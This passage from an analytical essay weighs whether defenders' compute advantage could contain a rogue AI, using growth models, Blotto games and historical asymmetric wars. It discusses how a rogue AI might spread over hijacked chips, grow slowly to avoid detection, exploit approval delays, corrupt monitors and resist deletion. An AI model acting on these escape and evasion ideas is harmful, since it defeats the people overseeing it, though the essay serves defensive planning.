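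A much larger share therefore makes up for only a short delay. With a doubling time of three days, ten times as many chips give the defenders only ten more days. Responding ten days sooner would help just as much and would probably be much cheaper than building another 144 million H100e.

The calculation assumes that the defenders do nothing until the rogue AI matches their compute. The ratio of their compute to the rogue AI's when they begin to act is a more useful figure. If they need one week to detect the rogue AI and two more to agree on a response, a fleet that doubles every three days will have grown 128-fold by then. The defenders would still have 125 times the compute of the smallest fleet, but only 12.5 times that of the middle one and 1.25 times that of the largest. If they had mobilized only the 240,000 H100e assumed for the first week, they would have about twice the compute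 of the smallest fleet and less than a fifth of the middle one's.

These figures leave out some facts that favor the defenders. The largest is the limit on how many machines a rogue AI can reach. If one AI chip in a thousand is open to attack, a rogue AI can take only 16,000 H100e. The smallest fleet would reach that limit after four doublings, or 12 days, and the defenders would still have about 1,000 times as much compute. If the AI could also take everything small cloud companies hold, at most 2.7 million H100e, the defenders' advantage could fall to about 6 to 1.

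Defenders can also take some measures before they agree on a full plan. A fleet that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day. If companies found and cleaned 10% of its machines each day, the doubling time would rise to five and a half days, and the smallest fleet would need 77 days instead of 42 to catch up. If they cleaned more than 21% a day, the fleet would shrink. The defenders' extra agents could share this work, and rapid growth would make the fleet easier to find.

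A rogue AI could grow slowly to stay undetected. Defenders could not respond until they noticed it, which might take months.

Some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, so *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic measures set up in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. It recommends them mainly for accidents, such as AI agents competing for resources in a way nobody intended. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, it instead recommends escalating steps that officials authorize. That seems prudent, because a rogue AI could set off an automatic shutdown on purpose, but requiring authorization keeps the human delay when the AI is trying to exploit that delay. The mildest steps, such as closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, could perhaps be automatic in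 both cases.

### Contests decided by one act

A larger share can be almost decisive when each side can win part of what they are fighting over, and nearly useless when the attacker needs only one breach. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives formulas for both cases using Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides spread limited budgets over several contests and the side that commits more to a contest wins it. In the version with the simplest solution, each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

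If each side keeps the value of the contests it wins, a defender with R times the attacker's budget, where R is at least 1, expects to keep

1 − 1/(2R)

of the total. If the attacker needs to win only one of n equally exposed weak points, the defender's chance of holding all of them is

1 − n/(2R) when R is at least n, and R/(2n) when it is smaller.

If there are n weak points, the attacker's best strategy is to put its whole budget into one chosen at random, while the defender has to cover them all equally. This has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget by n.

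| Resource ratio | Share kept if the stakes divide | Chance of no breach, 100 weak points | 1,000 weak points | 10,000 weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 to 1 | 99.7% | 69% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1,600 to 1 | 99.97% | 97% | 69% | 8% |
| 16,000 to 1 | 99.997% | 99.7% | 97% | 69% |

At 160 to 1, the defenders keep nearly everything in a contest over divisible stakes but have only an 8% chance of protecting a thousand weak points. The model understates the defenders' chances in some ways. Real weak points are not equally dangerous, and one software patch can close the same hole in a million machines. Defenders can also commit resources before the contest starts, so that those defenses need no approval on the day of the attack. Paarporn and Marden treat such early commitments as a head start on particular contests.

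The model is too favorable to the defenders when an act needs few resources and extra defensive resources don't stop it. Suppose a rogue AI needs 1,000 H100e for a month (an invented figure) to design a deadly pathogen, and a laboratory willing to make it. All three rogue fleets have enough chips, so it makes no difference whether the defenders have 160 or 16,000 times as many. The outcome depends on whether somebody stops the order at the laboratory, and on how well people are protected if nobody does. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* speculatively rates biology as strongly favoring offense at present.

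Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defensive technology would advance too. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could by then install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. This is a good answer to scenarios in which the attacker's industry transforms the world while everyone else's barely changes, but a weaker one to a rogue AI that needs only one laboratory, because the filters have to be in place before the attack and millions of building owners would have to agree to install them.

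More investment on both sides doesn't clearly favor either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. The idea is that defenders who search thoroughly eventually leave attackers few flaws to find. But Pilz and colleagues cite the same work as finding that the effect varies widely between technologies, and that missiles, for example, probably favor offense.

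*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason for doubt even in cybersecurity. In its model, attackers can use AI to degrade the defender's AI systems, and they gain more by doing so when the defender has installed more of them. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink as it spends more. For example, a rogue AI might corrupt a widely used monitoring system.

### When a larger share matters

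The symmetry argument is most convincing when three conditions hold.

- **Divisible stakes:** each side can win part of what is at issue, so a small loss stays small.
- **Repeated rounds:** the contest consists of many separate moves, and the defenders can learn from one before the next.
- **Recoverable losses:** whatever the defenders lose in one round, they can rebuild or retake with their remaining resources.

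The fight over computing power itself meets all three fairly well. If a rogue AI takes 5,000 servers on Monday, their owners can clean them on Thursday, fix the vulnerability it used and still have the rest of their machines. Slow approval means the defender loses more in each round, but a defender with a hundred times the resources can lose many rounds and keep going. The same is true of most fraud and ransomware for the country as a whole, though not for every victim, since a hospital's patients may die during an outage.

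Repeated rounds help the defenders only if they can recover from their losses. Suppose they stop 99% of attacks. If they lose 1% of their servers to each successful attack and then replace them, they can continue indefinitely. If a single success would defeat them permanently, their chance of surviving a hundred independent attacks is 37%. They could face many attacks, because a rogue AI need not wait until it is likely to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model whose developer will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

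Whether a loss is recoverable depends partly on preparation. Gruetzemacher recommends stockpiling food and medicine, building spare power capacity, and giving people physical switches that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure. Such measures could allow people to recover, though with heavy losses, from some attacks that would otherwise be final. They cost a great deal of money and take years, so they suit actors who have far more resources than their opponent but cannot act quickly.

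## How well material strength has predicted who wins wars

If the symmetry argument held for wars, a state with ten times its opponent's resources would expect to get about 91% of what they were fighting over. Wars are the best-studied contests between unequal sides. Across two centuries of them, the stronger side has usually won when the gap was large, but the standard measure of strength is surprisingly bad at predicting how disputes end.

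### An average of six shares

That measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on conflicts. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total in six quantities. The table shows the calculation for China and the United States in 2012, using rounded, approximate shares.

| Quantity | China | United States |
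|---|---|---|
| Total population | 19% | 4% |
| Urban population | 19% | 7% |
| Iron and steel production | 47% | 6% |
| Energy consumption | 22% | 18% |
| Military spending | 7% | 41% |
| Military personnel | 11% | 8% |
| **Average (CINC)** | **21%** | **14%** |

Researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both. China's ratio against the United States is 21 / (21 + 14), or 60%. By this measure China was one and a half times as strong, although the United States spent about six times as much on its armed forces. Steel accounts for more than a third of China's score, and most of that steel went into buildings, bridges and consumer goods.

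### Subtracting the cost of running a country

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total yearly output) both exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries. Both measures count a country's resources without deducting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A country with a billion poor citizens may have a very large economy but very little left over for competing with a rival.

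Beckley instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head. In 2012 the American economy was about 1.9 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and its output per head was about 8.2 times as high. Multiplying the two gives the United States an advantage of about 16 to 1, whereas CINC puts China ahead. With GDP adjusted for differences in prices, the American advantage is only about 5 to 1, so the estimate still depends heavily on how one measures output.

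Beckley tested GDP times GDP per head as a measure of power on long rivalries between great powers, such as the one between Britain and China in the 19th century. China had the larger economy for much of that time but kept losing. Over a larger set of wars and disputes, Beckley's measure predicted the winner more often than either GDP alone or the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

The formula equals population times the square of GDP per head, so doubling a country's population doubles its score, and doubling its GDP per head quadruples it. It is a convenient shortcut, and no theory requires the exponent to be exactly two.

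In 2020, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed a more literal way to make the deduction, called surplus domestic product. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes it as GDP minus the minimum a country must spend to keep its population alive. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $60 billion. One has 100 million people producing $600 each, and the other has 20 million producing $3,000 each. If a person needs $500 a year to survive, the first country has a surplus of $10 billion and the second has $50 billion. Beckley's formula also puts the second country ahead by 5 to 1, though the two methods won't usually give the same ratio.

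### Barely better than guessing

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The ratio did barely better than random guessing.

They then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. They used machine learning to find which combinations of the six quantities had predicted the results of past disputes, instead of giving each quantity equal weight. The DOE score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio.

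Because both measures use the same data, the gain must come from a better way of combining the numbers. Equal weights, for example, make steel no more important in 1910 than in 2000, which seems wrong. But ten times a very small improvement can still be modest. If the capability ratio removed 1% of the error that guessing leaves (an invented figure), DOE would remove 10%, and the other 90% would come from luck and everything the six quantities don't capture.

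This doesn't show that strength is useless, because many disputes are between states of similar strength, where no measure of strength could do much to predict the winner, and many end without a clear winner. Looking only at wars in which one side was much stronger is a fairer test of whether a large advantage wins.

### When one side was much stronger

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) measured each side's strength in wars between 1800 and 1998 by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if that figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

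That threshold is lower than it sounds, since a state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers would pass it. A state with 160 times as many of both would have a ratio of 12,800 to 1. So most of these wars may have been much more evenly matched than a contest between the defenders' total compute and even the largest rogue fleet's.

The weaker side won 57 of the 196 wars with a listed outcome, or 29%, so predicting a win for the stronger side every time would have been right about 71% of the time. The weaker side won a much larger share of wars as the two centuries went on, as the table shows by starting date. The last column gives Arreguín-Toft's figures for how often the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy.

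| War began | Wars | Weaker side prevailed | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 (13%) | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 (19%) | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 (36%) | 16% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 (52%) | 22% |

The "prevailed" count overstates how often the weaker side won, because it treats stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. The Korean War is one of the 23 wars in the bottom row, although neither side won it.

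Some of the upsets also result from the weight the measure gives to population. The Second Opium War of 1856–60 appears as a defeat for the stronger side even though Britain and France won it, so China must have been rated stronger because of its huge population. Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's victory in 1967 appear as upsets for the same reason. About eight of the 57 upsets seem to be victories of a richer state over a more populous one. Excluding them lowers the weaker side's share of wins from 29% to 26%, so Beckley's criticism explains some of the upsets but not most of them.

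### Matching and opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Weaker sides pursue an indirect strategy through guerrilla warfare, and stronger sides do so by attacking civilians or bombing cities. When both sides choose the same approach, the weaker side has no protection from the other's strength. When they choose opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid decisive battles and drag the war out until the stronger side gives up.

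The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, and the weaker side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years rather than 2.69. Even without outside help, the weaker side was about three times as likely to win when the approaches differed as when they matched.

But the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the wars, and the weaker side won 14 of those. It also won 35 of the 147 wars with matching approaches, so most of its victories came in wars it should have lost according to the theory.

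The theory also explains little of the rise in the weaker side's success rate from 13% to 52%. If the weaker side had always won 24% of wars with matching approaches and 63% of wars with opposite approaches, its success rate would have risen only from 26% to about 33% as the share of wars with opposite approaches grew from 6% to 22%. The weaker side also won more often in wars with matching approaches, taking 2 of the 30 that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began after 1949.

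Something else must have changed. In 2009 Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined a separate set of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and also found that states had become much less likely to win. They attributed this to the mechanization of armies. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies have less contact with local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. If they are right, mechanization made armies stronger but worse at finding insurgents.

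### Fifty to one in Vietnam

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States was about 50 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965. It had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The United States committed only part of its resources to the war.

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four contests. The bombing of North Vietnam failed to break its leaders' will. In pitched battles between regular units, American firepower won overwhelmingly. Large sweeps against guerrillas in the South failed, partly because artillery and air strikes killed so many civilians. A harsher campaign against the guerrillas and their supporters then succeeded militarily. By 1969 the North had suffered a military defeat, but it was willing to wait longer than the American public, which had expected a quick victory. The United States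 withdrew in 1973.

Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake. Their survival doesn't depend on the result, so voters or rival politicians eventually force them to stop. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this pressure ended the American war in Vietnam but doubts that it follows from strength alone. American leaders thought a great deal was at stake there, and held back partly for fear of drawing in China. In his view, the pressure to stop becomes dangerous only when victory takes longer than people expected.

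Past wars also show some effects of breaking the legal limits that legitimate actors face. Arreguín-Toft finds that attacking civilians can be effective against guerrillas because it deprives them of shelter and support, but the advantage tends not to last. French forces used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the public found out, opposition grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and France gave up the country within four years.

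US Marines used a lawful alternative in Vietnam. Each small unit lived alongside a village's militia, protected that village, and then patrolled outward until it met the next unit. Arreguín-Toft takes this as evidence that an army can fight guerrillas within the laws of war, but not quickly. A company that must get permission before it cleans somebody else's server is in a similar position, and it can win if the slower method works before the harm becomes irreversible.

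### How armies use what they have

Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the standard measures of material strength had predicted victory little better than a coin toss, and that how armies used their forces mattered more. Since the First World War, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy any army that moves in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others keep the enemy under fire, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the modern system.

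A skilled army can limit the damage that a much richer opponent does. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British armored divisions with enormous air support attacked a smaller German force near Caen but failed to break through its deep defenses. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi units were badly dug in and posted few lookouts, which left them highly vulnerable to American technology. Stephen Biddle argues that better weapons magnify the difference between a skilled army and an unskilled one.

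Biddle's evidence comes from conventional land battles, and his theory may explain results better than it forecasts them, because an army's skill is easier to judge after a battle than before. Still, the theory is a problem for the assumption that a well-resourced side can copy any strategy open to its rival. Many armies never managed to adopt the modern system, even though it was no secret. Adopting it requires long training and letting junior officers make decisions, which some governments are afraid to allow. Similarly, a cloud company may not let its security staff isolate a data center without approval, even if it knows it should.

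### The wars that never happened

All these figures share a bias. States choose whether to fight, and a state that expects to lose badly will often give in. Czechoslovakia surrendered its border regions to Germany in 1938 without a war, and Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in 1940. These victories for the stronger side could not appear in Arreguín-Toft's data set, which included only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

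Suppose 100 weak states face demands from much stronger neighbors. Eighty would each have a 2% chance of winning a war, so they give in. The other 20 have mountains, a secret ally or unusually determined soldiers, which give them each a 40% chance, and they fight. Historians would find that the weak won about 40% of the wars. If all 100 had fought, the weak would have won fewer than 10%.

This selection effect makes strength look less useful than it is. When both sides agree about who is stronger, the weaker one has a reason to concede early, and strength affects the terms of the peace instead of the outcome of a war. The effect could also explain part of Carroll and Kenkel's result, because a state can choose whether to resist a threat as well as whether to fight a war.

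There is also a bias in the other direction, because strong states avoid wars that look too costly, which removes some of their likely failures from the record. Nobody can observe wars that never happened, so the size of the correction is unknown, but 71% probably underestimates how often a much stronger side would win if it had to fight everyone.

### From armies to chips

Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources applies to compute almost unchanged. The world's total chip count resembles GDP, and the compute that defenders could redirect resembles surplus domestic product, because hospitals, banks and other customers need some of the chips to keep society running. Arreguín-Toft halves the stronger side's total to allow for other commitments. The reduction is much larger in the illustrative figures for mobilizable compute, where defenders can redirect only 1.5% of the operating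 stock in the first week.

Hiding places matter for a rogue AI too. Guerrillas need terrain or a border where the stronger army can't follow, and people who supply them. The equivalents for a rogue AI are machines that nobody watches and companies that rent compute to anonymous customers. Lyall and Wilson's finding suggests that defenders should worry at least as much about information as about strength, because more chips are of little use if their owners don't know where to look.

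Bargaining between strong and weak states is a poor guide to bargaining with a rogue AI. A weak state often gives in to a strong one because it expects to survive and keep most of what it has. A rogue AI that expects its opponents to delete it has much less reason to surrender, however large their advantage. Governments could offer to preserve it, but neither side would have a good way to check that the other was keeping its word. The defenders should therefore expect to fight some contests that a weak state would have avoided by giving in.

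The will to fight also differs, mostly in the defenders' favor. North Vietnam won by outlasting an opponent that could withdraw. People facing an AI that threatens their own power grids and hospitals don't have that option, so they are unlikely to give up just because the fight takes four years instead of one. They might still stop fighting if the rogue AI stays small and does only occasional damage, since many countries already tolerate some cybercrime.

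Copying favors the rogue AI. An army that loses nine-tenths of its soldiers needs years to recruit and train new ones, while an AI can restore its numbers as fast as it finds machines to run on. Defenders can copy their own agents too, but they can't win just by inflicting losses if a few surviving copies of the rogue AI can replace the rest. Past wars offer little evidence about this kind of opponent. Arreguín-Toft leaves out the few wars in which the balance of forces shifted dramatically toward equality during the fighting, and a rogue AI that doubled its copies every few days would cause that kind of shift.
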